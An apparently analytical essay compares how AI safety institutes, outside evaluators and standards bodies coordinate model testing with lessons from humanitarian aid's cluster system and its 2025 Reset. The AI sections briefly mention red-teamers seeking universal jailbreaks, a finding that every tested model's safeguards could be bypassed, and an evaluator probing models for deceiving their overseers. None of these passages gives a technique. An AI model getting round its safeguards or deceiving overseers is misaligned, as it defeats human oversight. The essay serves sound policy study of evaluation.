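# Coordination among AI safety institutes, outside evaluators and standards bodies: lessons from humanitarian aid reform

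## Who tests advanced AI, and why compare them with aid agencies

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, a growing number of other organisations have tested those models for dangers. The tests check, for instance, whether a model can help a novice make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network, and whether a determined user can get round its refusals. Governments run some of these testing bodies, and firms and nonprofits run others. Standards bodies write technical rules for the testing.

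These bodies grew up separately, and nobody assigned them roles. Two may ask the same model the same questions in the same month while another danger goes unexamined, and the company that trained the model has to answer everyone. Humanitarian aid had this problem earlier, when dozens of agencies arrived at the same disaster. From 2005 the United Nations and its partners tried to fix it by naming a lead agency for each sector of relief work, and later by sharing surveys of people's needs and reducing the number of report forms. Donors and agencies then paid independent evaluators to find out what these changes had achieved. Aid is worth studying because AI testing, whose oldest dedicated government institute is three years old, has no comparable record. No published study appears to compare the two fields, so the parallel is an argument and not an established finding.

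### Government institutes

In this field, a developer is a company that trains the most capable models. An AI institute is a government body that tests such models or studies how to test them, whatever its official name. These names change often. The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2026, when Roll Call covered it in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. By the autumn it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department.

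In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a common forum for the institutes (*Mission Statement*, 2024). Since December 2025 the forum has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). India and China were not founding members but have their own bodies.

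Most of the budget figures below come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief in which the think tank CFG compared the early institutes in about September 2024. CFG examined six of them closely and had little to report on the rest. Figures for the newer British funding come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Body | Began | Published money or staff | Power over developers | Main task |
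|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | Task force April 2023, institute November 2023 | £100 million at first; a further £120 million announced October 2026; over 100 technical staff | None to compel access | Tests models before and after release; research on safeguards |
| United States: CAISSI | Leadership named February 2024 | $10 million for 2024/25 | No founding statute; a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 | Tests models; works on standards |
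| European Union: AI Office | May 2024 | €46.5 million to set up | Enforces the EU's AI Act | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluation of models for large-scale risks |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Unclear in 2024 | None to regulate | Designs test methods; research towards standards |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | June 2022 | S$50 million grant in 2022 | None to regulate | Testing, safer model design, tracing AI-made content |
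| France: INESIA, a grouping of state bodies | Evaluation centre July 2024, INESIA January 2025 | Unclear in 2024 | None to regulate | New tests and the equipment to run them |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | None to regulate | Research on AI risks |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | – | None to regulate | Testing and research |
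| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | – | None to regulate | Advice to government on risks |
| Kenya: government office | In the Network from November 2024 | – | – | Takes part in the Network |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | – | None to regulate | Research spread across universities |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | – | None to regulate | Links existing institutes; contact with foreign counterparts |

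The sums cover different periods and are only roughly comparable. Even so, they differ widely, which matters for sharing work because a body with ten million dollars a year cannot repeat everything that a body with ten times as much has done.

Legal power is distributed differently from money. In CFG's comparison, the EU AI Office was the only institute with regulatory powers. The Office is part of the European Commission, which can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself from 2 August 2026 under the EU's 2024 AI Act. The Commission can also order a model off the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Yet in September 2024, more than 100 days after its launch, the Office still had no chief scientist and no head for its AI safety unit, whereas the British task force had published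 a progress report and hired experienced researchers within 81 days. This staffing information is now two years old, but it shows that the body with the legal power to test models may not be the one most able to do so.

Britain's institute is able to test advanced AI, but it depends on the goodwill of developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it "has no legal power to compel companies to share models". In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* listed this missing power among ten gaps in British arrangements and pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. The committee also observed that firms in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, build most of the leading models.

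The British government has moved some way towards compulsion. In October 2026 it tabled a clause for a cyber security bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as letting ministers inspect AI companies, have their models tested and punish refusal. Smith objects to the clause and reads it broadly, since the bill would reach AI companies through the suppliers of essential services, such as an energy company that uses a model. A month later, the Commons committee still listed access powers as missing.

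The American institute is less settled. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, called it a "tiny" division with no permanent leader and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. PBS News carried the same story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which added that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. For other countries, the end of publication is probably the more practical loss, because their institutes cannot build on results they do not see.

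### Outside evaluators and standards bodies

An outside evaluator is a firm or nonprofit, independent of the developer, that tests the developer's models. METR, an American nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) can finish. Apollo Research, a London firm, looks for signs that a model deceives the people who oversee it. Some firms write tests for others to use. In October 2026, Scale AI partnered with the American institute to publish DualChem, a test set that helps government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An evaluator can be more independent of some developers than of others. Meta, itself a developer, bought a large minority stake in Scale in 2025.

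Evaluators rely on grants, donations or fees, and developers often pay the fees. There is also a growing commercial market for checking AI systems of all kinds, not only the most advanced. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a British government estimate that the domestic industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. Firms that sell tests have little reason to back proposals to cut repeated testing.

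Standards bodies write agreed technical rules that companies, auditors and sometimes courts apply. They do not usually test models themselves. In 2023, two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, jointly published a standard for how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and an auditor can certify a company against it. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are jointly writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the European Commission has accepted one of these standards, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act.

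The roles of the standards bodies and the institutes overlap. CFG listed standard setting as a role of the British, American and European institutes, and when the Treasury announced new money for Britain's institute, it included developing technical standards among the purposes. So at least three sorts of public or semi-public body are writing rules for testing, not counting the developers' own rules.

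### How a pre-release test works

In a pre-release test, someone outside the developer tests a model before the public can use it. The developer starts the process because it holds the model, and it decides whether to let outsiders in, how many days they get, and which version they see. Britain's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the government had spent weeks working with developers and the US government to keep the institute's early access, and that the institute's scientists were now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

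Once testers have access to a model, they examine what it can do and how well its safeguards work. The British institute has published work on models' abilities in cyber security, chemistry and biology. To test safeguards, it uses red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They search for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way, although safeguards were improving.

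The AI Security Institute tells developers enough about its test results for them to fix problems. In a written answer of April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said the institute assesses safeguards in close collaboration with companies and suggests mitigations to them. The institute also informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments about emerging capabilities and risks, which it counts among its main tasks. The public learns less. The institute's first report on trends, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years and gave the results in aggregate, as techUK noted in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A non-allied government that wanted to know about a particular model would have found little in the report to act on.

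Anyone can download and test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, because the developer has published the numbers that make it work. The AI Security Institute tested two such models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. However, outside evaluators can download an open-weight model only when everyone else can, and nobody can take the release back.

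### Duplication, replication, gap and burden

Complaints about poor coordination tend to run several problems together, and the remedies for them conflict.

Duplication is repeated work that adds no new information. Two institutes duplicate each other when they run the same published chemistry questions on the same version of a model with the same settings, as do three aid organisations that ask the same displaced families about their tents in the same week. The waste can be costly in AI. The British institute warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", in a briefing covered by MLex as *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A test on a small computing budget can miss abilities that a model would show on a larger one, so a government may learn less from two cheap tests than from a single expensive one.

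Replication means repeating work independently to check the first result. If one institute's team fails to find an ability in a model, a second institute can have its own staff try to elicit that ability with their own methods. An aid agency can likewise check a reported malnutrition rate by having a new team measure a new sample of children.

Duplication and replication can look identical from outside, since both involve two teams testing one model for the same danger. They differ in whether the teams would make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has a probability *p* = 0.2 of missing a dangerous ability that the model has. Two fully independent teams both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the second team merely copies the first, both miss it with probability 0.2, so the second test does not improve the chance of detection. Between those extremes,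 the chance that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *ρ* is the correlation between the two teams' misses. At *ρ* = 0.5, the chance is 0.12.

Shared tools increase the correlation. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like it to become the industry standard because it lowers costs for newcomers. That is a real benefit, but a fault in the software could affect many supposedly separate results at once.

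A gap is a need or risk that nobody covers, either because each body assumes another does or because none can. In AI, outside testers may all examine the version of a model about to go on sale, while nobody outside the developer checks how it uses a stronger version internally. The Commons committee listed weak controls on such internal use among the ten gaps it identified. In aid, agencies may serve a refugee camp well but miss families staying with relatives in the next town.

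Burden is the time, money and attention that people must spend on responding to assessments and writing reports. A developer's safety team bears it when five testers each want their own briefing, account and set of documents in the two weeks before a release. So does a local clinic that has to report the same vaccinations to six donors in six formats. Burden can be heavy even without duplication, if every question is new, and the remedy then is to change how the questions are asked rather than to ask fewer of them.

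### The comparison with aid

In both aid and AI testing, some organisations pay, some examine, others answer to the examiners, and other people depend on the result.

| Part | In humanitarian aid | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Pays and sets terms | Donors, mostly governments | Governments; also developers that hire evaluators |
| Examines and reports | UN agencies and large aid organisations | AI institutes and outside evaluators |
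| Answers the questions | Smaller aid organisations and affected people | Developers |
| Depends on the outcome | People affected by war or disaster | The public, and states with few testers of their own |

The word "recipient" is harder to apply to AI testing than to aid. In aid, the family that answers the survey is usually the family that needs the tent, so a reform that spares it repeated interviews and still delivers the tent clearly helps it. In AI, the developer bears the burden of testing, while the public, or a smaller state such as Kenya, needs to know the results, so either side could be called the recipient.

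A reform can therefore please one recipient and harm the other. If institutes agreed to accept one another's results instead of running their own tests (known in trade and standards as mutual recognition), developers would deal with fewer institutes, but the public would be safer only if the remaining tests were good and their results were shared. The Network's founding members did consider the public, promising to share information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development "where appropriate".

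The comparison with aid is weakest on power. A displaced family can hardly refuse the agency that controls the food, whereas a developer can refuse a tester, delay it or choose another. Some developers told CFG's researchers that they had worked with the British institute because it did the best work. This evidence is anecdotal and the motive is respectable, but an aid donor would worry about letting companies choose who tests them. CFG raised the opposite worry about the EU AI Office, that companies may be slower to trust a body that enforces the law. It is still unclear which effect is stronger, and the answer matters a great deal for any plan to put one institute in the lead.

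The two fields also differ in who can act on the results. When an aid survey finds a village without clean water, the finding normally feeds into a plan to supply it, and the agency that did the survey may be able to deliver the water itself. An AI institute that finds a dangerous ability cannot fix the problem itself and has to persuade the developer, or a government with the power to act. The Commons committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public assessment and the company's own disagree. Aid reformers gave lead agencies a duty to fill gaps, but in AI that duty would be narrower and would cover only running the missing tests.

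AI testing also involves more secrecy than aid work. Aid agencies can usually publish a map of broken wells, though they have to keep some information secret, such as the location of people fleeing a militia. A full account of how a model helped with a nerve agent would be dangerous to publish, and developers keep unreleased models secret from competitors.

Governments compete over AI more openly than donors do over relief. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked developers in September 2026 to hold back new models from Britain's institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute went 17 days without its usual access.

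## Lead agencies in humanitarian aid: the cluster system, 2005 to 2026

Relief agencies seldom exclude one another as openly as governments now do in AI, but before 2005 it was often unclear which agency was responsible for what. In 2004 Jan Egeland, the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator and most senior aid official, commissioned a review of the whole humanitarian system. The reviewers found serious gaps in several kinds of relief, including clean water, camp management and the protection of civilians from violence. They also found that the UN, the Red Cross and nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) coordinated badly with one another.

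Before 2005, most crisis countries held meetings for each sector of relief, such as health or shelter, but nobody could be sure in advance who would run them. That year the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), made up of the heads of the main UN and non-UN aid organisations, named a lead agency for each sector. A cluster is the group of organisations that work in one sector under its lead agency. According to *Cluster Approach Evaluation 2 Synthesis Report* (Steets, Grünewald and colleagues, 2010), clusters, unlike the older meetings, had a worldwide lead and a permanent global forum. The lead also had to be the provider of last resort, filling a gap itself if nobody else would.

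By 2010 there were eleven clusters. For example, the World Health Organization (WHO) led the health cluster, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, led the clusters for nutrition and for water and sanitation. Two clusters, logistics and emergency telecommunications, served aid organisations rather than the public. The World Food Programme (WFP) led logistics, and three UN agencies jointly led emergency telecommunications.

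### How a cluster works

A cluster starts when the agencies in a country agree that the crisis needs one. The Humanitarian Coordinator, the senior UN aid official there, secures that agreement and settles who will lead. The default is the global lead, but another organisation can do it. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, UNICEF led the early shelter cluster although it was not the global lead for shelter.

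The lead agency then appoints a coordinator, who holds meetings daily, quarterly or somewhere in between, depending on the crisis. Members tell one another where they are working and try to avoid serving the same village twice. They may agree on common practices, such as the contents of a food parcel, and they prepare joint appeals to donors. According to the emergency handbook of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, this arrangement spreads accountability across the leads, so no single agency answers for the entire response. Overall accountability rests with the Humanitarian Coordinator.

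The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) is responsible for problems that fall between clusters. The head of its country office usually chairs a forum of the cluster coordinators. According to the Logistics Cluster, this forum takes guidance from senior aid officials in the country and passes concerns to them. OCHA also manages information that several clusters need, but it has no formal authority over the coordinators, who report to the heads of their own agencies.

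If members leave a need unmet, the lead is supposed to find someone to meet it or do so itself. Suppose a flood destroys 10,000 homes and the members of the shelter cluster have tents for 7,000 families. Under the original idea, the lead would supply the other 3,000 tents from its own stocks or budget. In its 2008 guidance, the IASC softened this by asking the lead to do its utmost and, if it lacks the means, to appeal to donors for more. A lead that appealed and got nothing would have done its duty even though 3,000 families still had no tents.

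Clusters are temporary, and the lead should eventually hand its work to national authorities or local organisations, but many clusters never planned for this. In a survey of aid workers by Steets and colleagues, 140 people answered a question on closure. Of these, 36% said their cluster had a handover strategy and 33% said it had none. Some described clusters that had "faded away". The IASC (2024) issued guidance on handing over and closing clusters in October 2024, nineteen years after it created them.

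### What the evaluators found in 2007 and 2010

The IASC had asked for an independent evaluation from the start. Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues evaluated the first phase in *Cluster Approach Evaluation* (2007), interviewing more than 400 people, collecting 334 survey responses and visiting four countries. They concluded that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks despite a confused introduction, because lead agencies now paid attention to the whole sector, not only their own projects. But they saw no increase in accountability. No poorly performing agency in the countries they examined had given up its lead at the Humanitarian Coordinator's request. They also doubted that anyone knew how the provider of last resort would work in practice.

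The second phase, by Steets and colleagues, is the fullest assessment of clusters. Between September and December 2009, eight evaluators from two research institutes studied Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Myanmar, the occupied Palestinian territory and Uganda. They sat in on cluster meetings, interviewed aid workers and officials, held discussions with affected people and rated clusters on 19 indicators. They also ran a survey, which 241 people answered.

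Leadership had improved. Most lead agencies had accepted the role and were paying for coordinators, and newly arrived organisations knew whom to contact. NGOs that had first seen clusters as a UN takeover now mostly supported them. But the coordinators varied widely in quality. Many were junior, untrained or too busy with other work, especially outside the capitals, where most of the practical coordination had to happen. The telecommunications cluster had three leads, which caused confusion about who was in charge.

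The evaluators also found that clusters reduced duplication. Organisations discovered in meetings that they were planning similar projects for the same area. The evidence of reduced duplication was strongest where a cluster kept a database of who had received help. Some neglected problems got more attention, particularly violence against women and the protection of children. Clusters otherwise had a limited effect on coverage. Affected people in Myanmar, Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Palestinian territory noticed no marked change in the aid they received when clusters arrived.

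Coordination cost little relative to the aid itself. Global appeals between 2006 and 2008 raised over $57 million for training, stocks and guidance, or about 0.74% of humanitarian aid in 2006 and 2007. Cluster coordination in the Palestinian territory received more than $4.6 million in 2009, a little over 0.6% of aid to the territory, and the share in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was similar. The evaluators put the total at under 1%. Adding the global and national shares would give about 1.3%, although the shares cover different years and the global money was partly a start-up cost.

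The more serious omission is staff time. People who regularly attended cluster meetings typically said that coordination took up around a quarter of their working hours, and the evaluators could not put a price on that time. A small organisation that sends its only water engineer to a meeting every week builds fewer wells. A small AI evaluator would also lose working time to meetings, so a coordination budget is a poor measure of the total burden.

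Steets and colleagues judged that the benefits of clusters "already slightly outweigh" the costs and shortcomings. They noted that donors and agencies pay for coordination, but affected people suffer when it is missing. This is a fair argument for spending money on coordination, but it does not show that clusters were the best way to spend it.

The evaluators acknowledged that they had no country without clusters for comparison, since all six places they studied had them. They looked for regions within the six where clusters were inactive, but conditions there were too different. Information about the period before clusters was hard to obtain, and in the longer crises security, funding, weather and the movement of people had changed at the same time as the coordination. The evaluators therefore did not try to measure the effect on people's lives and could seldom credit clusters with a change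 in coverage. Eight people who had seen many clusters reached the "slightly outweigh" judgement without calculating it.

The survey deserves more caution than the team visits, because nearly everyone who answered it worked inside the cluster system. Of those asked whether clusters had built on existing coordination, 70% said yes, but the visiting teams often found that clusters had undermined it. Similarly, 43% said their clusters promoted accountability to affected people, but the teams had seen very little of it. AI institutes' accounts of their own cooperation deserve the same caution.

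### Why few leads act as provider of last resort

The survey result on the provider of last resort is harder to dismiss because the insiders were admitting a failure. Only 26% of the 173 people who answered had seen a lead agency act as provider of last resort, while 46% had not, 13% did not know, and 15% did not know what the term meant. Some of those who said no may have worked in places where no gap arose. Still, the country visits supported the survey result, and Stoddard and colleagues had already reported that large gaps were going unfilled.

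UNICEF could draw on emergency budget lines or borrow from its regular programmes, and WFP had a special account for the first days of an emergency. Most other lead agencies had no comparable funds, which is the main reason they became what the evaluators called "advocates of last resort". More money would not always have helped. Where fighting or a hostile government kept aid workers out of a district, a lead agency could do little about the cause, but it could sometimes put agencies without access in touch with an NGO that was already there.

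Steets and colleagues wanted to keep the original idea that lead agencies should fill gaps. They recommended that every lead have a flexible emergency budget or stocks, or that clusters draw on shared funds for the most urgent gaps. Without money set aside, a lead can only report the gaps it is supposed to fill. The same would be true of an AI institute that agreed to run the tests nobody else would run.

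### Problems between clusters and outside them

Naming a lead for each sector made responsibility within it clearer but did little for problems that crossed sectors. In Haiti, displaced families sheltered in schools that teachers needed back, which concerned both the shelter and education clusters. Land disputes in Myanmar and Uganda went largely unaddressed. Three clusters had overlapping claims to water and toilets in schools. OCHA's forums mostly shared information and did not look systematically for gaps or follow them up.

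The exception was the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A joint meeting there followed up on each cluster's recommendations, and in the province of North Kivu every forum had written terms stating its purpose and membership. OCHA privately assessed the clusters twice a year and gave the results to an able Humanitarian Coordinator, who used them to press the lead agencies to do their job. One country is weak evidence, but the evaluators also found that clusters generally worked better where OCHA had a strong office. A system of lead agencies seems to need someone who can monitor all of them and who reports to a superior willing to act on the findings.

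The clusters served local organisations and governments badly. Coordinators often held meetings in English or French, in cities that local groups could not easily reach, and distributed papers over the internet. In Haiti, the water cluster met at the same time as the relevant national meetings. In Chad, the health cluster decided to move a health centre from a camp to a village and did not tell the people in the camp. In Uganda and the Palestinian territory, clusters weakened coordination that local bodies were already doing.

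These failures all stem from the system's design. The IASC wanted the system to look the same in every emergency, and the evaluators observed that greater predictability leaves less room to adapt to what a country already has. International staff also had few incentives to adapt. The response in Myanmar showed that adapting was possible. It had local coordination hubs and an officer who worked with NGOs, and a regional body, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, led much of the work. Local participation grew, and local organisations became more capable as a result.

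Clusters were better at writing standards than at checking whether members followed them. Several adapted global standards to local conditions or wrote their own, often with governments, on subjects from nutrition to the care of rape victims. Yet the evaluators found no cluster that had a way to monitor compliance. Coordinators did not see policing members as their job and feared it would damage the partnership that attendance depended on. A lead agency that relies on goodwill for attendance may always find it awkward to report on its members, which is a reason to have a different body check compliance.

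### The Humanitarian Reset of 2025

For fifteen years the IASC adjusted this system without changing its basic structure. Funding then ran short as the United States began suspending and ending aid programmes in late January 2025. On 10 March the Emergency Relief Coordinator, Tom Fletcher, announced a reform called the Humanitarian Reset. ICVA, an international network of NGOs, noted in *A strategic briefing for NGOs* (2025) that work on efficiency had begun earlier, but objected that financial pressure was now driving decisions that should have come from a long-term plan.

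Fletcher asked the two chairs of an IASC policy group, Chaiban and Waaijman, to simplify the clusters. They sent their proposal, *The humanitarian Reset* (2025), to the agency heads on 9 June. They credited clusters with clearer leadership and stronger technical standards, and counted more than 20,000 national organisations taking part. They also called the system "too heavy, bureaucratic, burdensome, siloed" and too centred on the UN and on capital cities. Much of this repeats the 2010 evaluation. National organisations evidently had little say despite their numbers, since the chairs found that donors and some aid agencies still controlled money and decisions.

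The proposal reduced the eleven global clusters and four sub-groups to eight clusters. The sub-groups had all belonged to the protection cluster.

| Proposed cluster | What went into it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and shelter | Shelter, camp management, and the sub-group on housing, land and property | New joint leads since January, under the name Shelter, Land and Site Coordination |
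| Protection | Protection and its sub-groups on child protection, gender-based violence and mine action | One global team since February |
| Services | Logistics and emergency telecommunications | Merged |
| Education, food security, health, nutrition, water and sanitation | One existing cluster each | No merger proposed |
| None | Early recovery | To become a link with development agencies |

Chaiban and Waaijman judged possible mergers by whether the clusters had the same members, skills, government counterparts and target population, among other tests. Logistics and telecommunications passed easily because WFP already led both. The argument for merging the shelter, camp and land groups was that anyone who runs a camp also has to deal with housing and property rights. *SAG meeting* (2025), a record from the shelter cluster's advisory group, shows that at least one of the three groups was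 active in 43 countries, at least two in 29 and all three in 17. Aid organisations had already merged them in six countries.

The chairs rejected two other mergers: health with nutrition, and shelter with water. Health and nutrition shared some partners, but they usually dealt with different ministries and needed different expertise, and nutrition was tied as closely to food supply as to medicine. A joint cluster might neglect the specific aims of each. Shelter and water were a poor match because the water cluster serves a much larger population, including people who still have their homes but need clean water.

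These reasons are sensible but not conclusive. Uganda had run health, nutrition and HIV/AIDS as a single cluster years before. Chaiban worked for UNICEF and Waaijman for Save the Children, and the clusters their organisations led, for nutrition, water and education, all stayed separate. This does not show that the choice was self-interested, but people are rarely the best judges of whether their own post is necessary, and ICVA complained that lead agencies and coordinators had dominated the consultation.

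Perhaps more importantly, the chairs proposed that Humanitarian Coordinators and their country teams decide which clusters to activate and which to combine, so that a country with little acute malnutrition could do without a nutrition cluster. Stoddard and colleagues had found in 2007 that responses to sudden disasters lost focus when agencies activated as many as eleven clusters without asking whether each was necessary. The chairs also proposed that each cluster have a plan for closing from the day it opened.

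According to the IASC's *Bi-Annual Meeting Summary Record and Action Points* (2025), the agency heads who met on 17 June 2025 broadly agreed to simplify the clusters while allowing for local differences, and some wanted to go further. There were also calls to separate the agencies that set norms from those that deliver aid, which would have ended the double role of several lead agencies.

The mergers took most of the following year to carry out. The telecommunications cluster (ETC) reported that the coordinators of the two service clusters held workshops in December 2025 to prepare for the clusters' merger. In February 2026 the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC, 2026) announced that it and the International Organization for Migration had taken over the new shelter cluster. By March, when the IASC issued guidance on the protection merger, the Global Protection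 Cluster was working as one team with its former sub-groups.

Closing clusters has gone more slowly. In early 2025 a group of emergency directors proposed winding down humanitarian coordination faster in eight countries, which would cut the number of operations with a Humanitarian Coordinator from 28 to 20. According to the Health Cluster's *Humanitarian Programme Cycle implementation package*, only Cameroon, Colombia and Nigeria had clusters to close. After the March guidance, the Global Protection Cluster still described its clusters in all three countries as in transition.

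The reform has changed the global structure, but its effect on people in need remains unknown. Chaiban and Waaijman asked for an analysis of costs and savings, but no evaluation of the merged clusters appears to have been published yet. Lower spending could also mean weaker coordination. According to OCHA's figures in Humanitarian Action's *Cluster coordination at national level*, the global average for dedicated information management in clusters fell from 52% in 2023 to 50% in 2024, a decline that began before the American cuts.

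### Where the refugee system meets the clusters

The Reset also had to deal with an overlap between the clusters and UNHCR's refugee system, which dates from the start of the cluster system. Clusters cover internally displaced people, who have fled within their own country, but not refugees, who have crossed a border, because UNHCR has its own mandate to coordinate aid to refugees. (A separate UN agency is responsible for Palestinian refugees.) By ICVA's count, UNHCR's system had eight regional plans covering 51 countries in June 2025.

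The division causes problems when both groups live in the same place. A town near a border may shelter families who fled from the neighbouring country and others from a neighbouring province. They need much the same food, water and medicine, but two sets of officials plan for them and appeal to donors separately. Steets and colleagues found a related dispute in Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where UNHCR preferred to give aid based on whether people were displaced, while most other organisations preferred to give it based on need. The local clusters could not settle the dispute, which the global clusters had not tried to resolve.

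OCHA and UNHCR agreed on a joint note about such mixed settings in 2014. In 2025, Chaiban and Waaijman still found "fragmentation and confusion". They proposed that, where both systems operated, agencies use the clusters where appropriate, add a refugee expert to them, and have joint strategies and appeals. The heads of agencies told UNHCR and OCHA to streamline the arrangement.

UNHCR (2026) reported in March that the two bodies had introduced simpler models in 16 countries, while "safeguarding the accountability of UNHCR" for refugees. They had not yet prepared the memorandum on how they would work together everywhere. The shelter handover was also partial. According to *SAG Meeting Notes* (2025), UNHCR would give up the global lead but keep its commitments in the field. In March it was still leading or co-leading the cluster in 17 of 36 countries. UNHCR gave continuity as the reason, which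 is plausible, since changing the lead in the middle of a crisis causes problems of its own.

The overlap has probably lasted so long because the IASC did not give UNHCR its refugee mandate and cannot take it away. Agencies can share staff, plans and appeals where their mandates overlap, but this does not change the mandates. AI institutes that get their authority from different national governments can expect the same limit on any division of labour they agree among themselves.

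### When a lead serves others and when it competes with them

Two recent evaluations help explain why the same agency can be a good lead in one field and a difficult partner in another. WHO's *Formative evaluation of the Global Health Cluster* covers 2014 to 2025 and draws on documents, interviews, surveys and case studies. The evaluators concluded that the cluster had played a critical part in coordinating health responses with scarce resources. They found weaknesses in its funding, monitoring, strategic coherence and links with national health systems. Monitoring and national links were already weak in 2010, which suggests that better coordinators alone will not fix them.

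WFP (2026) reveals more about motives. The agency's evaluation office combined the findings of 65 evaluations of its work carried out since 2018. The office may favour its own agency, so its criticisms carry more weight than its praise.

Where WFP had a formally defined role, it nonetheless received specific praise for mobilising and delivering aid that few others could have delivered. In 2024 the logistics cluster supported 1,145 partner organisations in 45 countries and helped to run 246 convoys. Partners valued its flexibility as well as its scale. This kind of service benefits everyone involved, since WFP needs roads and warehouses for its own food and loses little by letting others use them.

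Where roles were less clear, WFP sometimes took charge without telling its partners early enough. Coordinating cash payments was especially difficult because several agencies give out cash and no one had settled who should do what. In Ukraine, WFP at times worked alone on cash and disagreed with others about how much to pay people. In Zimbabwe, it relied on its own staff and missed chances to work with others on farming and early warning. Competition between UN agencies for the same donors discouraged cooperation more generally.

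WFP had good information but did not always share enough of it. Its partners sometimes lacked details of how it chose whom to help. The gaps in sharing mattered most when WFP reduced or withdrew its aid, because other organisations then had too little notice to adjust their own.

WFP has a real argument for sometimes acting alone. If agreement takes three weeks and people will go hungry in one, an agency that can deliver food should not wait. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, other agencies were slower to respond and had less experience of emergencies. The evaluators accepted that acting alone could save time, but noted that it also took up time when agencies later had to sort out their disagreements. They thought WFP should work out the true cost of each approach.

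Control over money makes a lead's position harder still. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, clusters at first helped to decide which organisations received grants from a shared fund. Steets and colleagues found that this gave clusters the means to carry out their plans but damaged relations between members, who began trading support for one another's projects. The quality of funded projects sometimes fell. Under later rules, clusters set priorities and criteria but no longer chose the recipients. Elsewhere, some lead agencies were already paying most of their cluster's members, who therefore had an obvious reason not to complain about the lead.

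WFP's evaluators recommended that by December 2027 the agency decide which coordination bodies to take part in beyond its own clusters, and teach its staff to treat coordination as a basic requirement. The same recommendation would still let WFP act independently when needs are urgent.

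## Repeated needs assessments and shared aid databases

Agencies that work independently also tend to gather their own information, which burdens the people they question as well as the agencies themselves. A needs assessment is a study of what people in a crisis lack, how badly they need it and where they are. A team might interview 300 families in a flooded district, count the working wells and check food prices in the market. The agency uses the results to decide what to send and to show donors why the work deserves money.

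Several agencies can have good reasons to visit the same district. An engineer needs to know about the wells, a nutritionist needs to measure the children, and a survey from March may be useless by June. The problem arises when teams ask the same people the same questions at about the same time. During the 2010 evaluation of the clusters, people in Myanmar and Uganda told Steets and colleagues that several organisations had asked them identical or very similar questions. This happened even though clusters in all six countries evaluated shared assessment results with their members.

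Despite the extra questioning, the assessments left gaps in the data. They very rarely separated results by sex and age, so an agency could not use them to tell whether, say, older women were getting less food than other people.

### Why agencies keep their own assessments

Steets and colleagues gave three reasons for the repeated needs assessments. Many organisations had strong internal policies on how to assess needs, which a cluster could not easily change. Organisations also used assessments to raise funds and to establish themselves in an area. And most clusters paid little attention to the subject.

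An agency's internal policies can give it practical reasons to keep its own questionnaire, even if this looks like stubbornness. An agency that has used one questionnaire in twenty countries can compare this year's crisis with earlier ones, and it loses that ability if it adopts the local cluster's questionnaire. Its headquarters may also refuse to release money without the usual form.

The financial motive is harder to overcome, because an agency can lose by cooperating even when all agencies would gain if they all cooperated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five agencies compete for $1 million in grants. If they share one $40,000 survey and split the grants equally, each has $192,000 left after paying its share of the survey. An agency that also runs its own $40,000 survey might impress donors enough to win $300,000, leaving it with $252,000. The other four have the same incentive.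 Once all five run their own surveys, the grants are equal again, but each agency has only $160,000 left and families have answered five questionnaires instead of one. An agency that then gave up its survey alone might lose $100,000 in grants to save $40,000.

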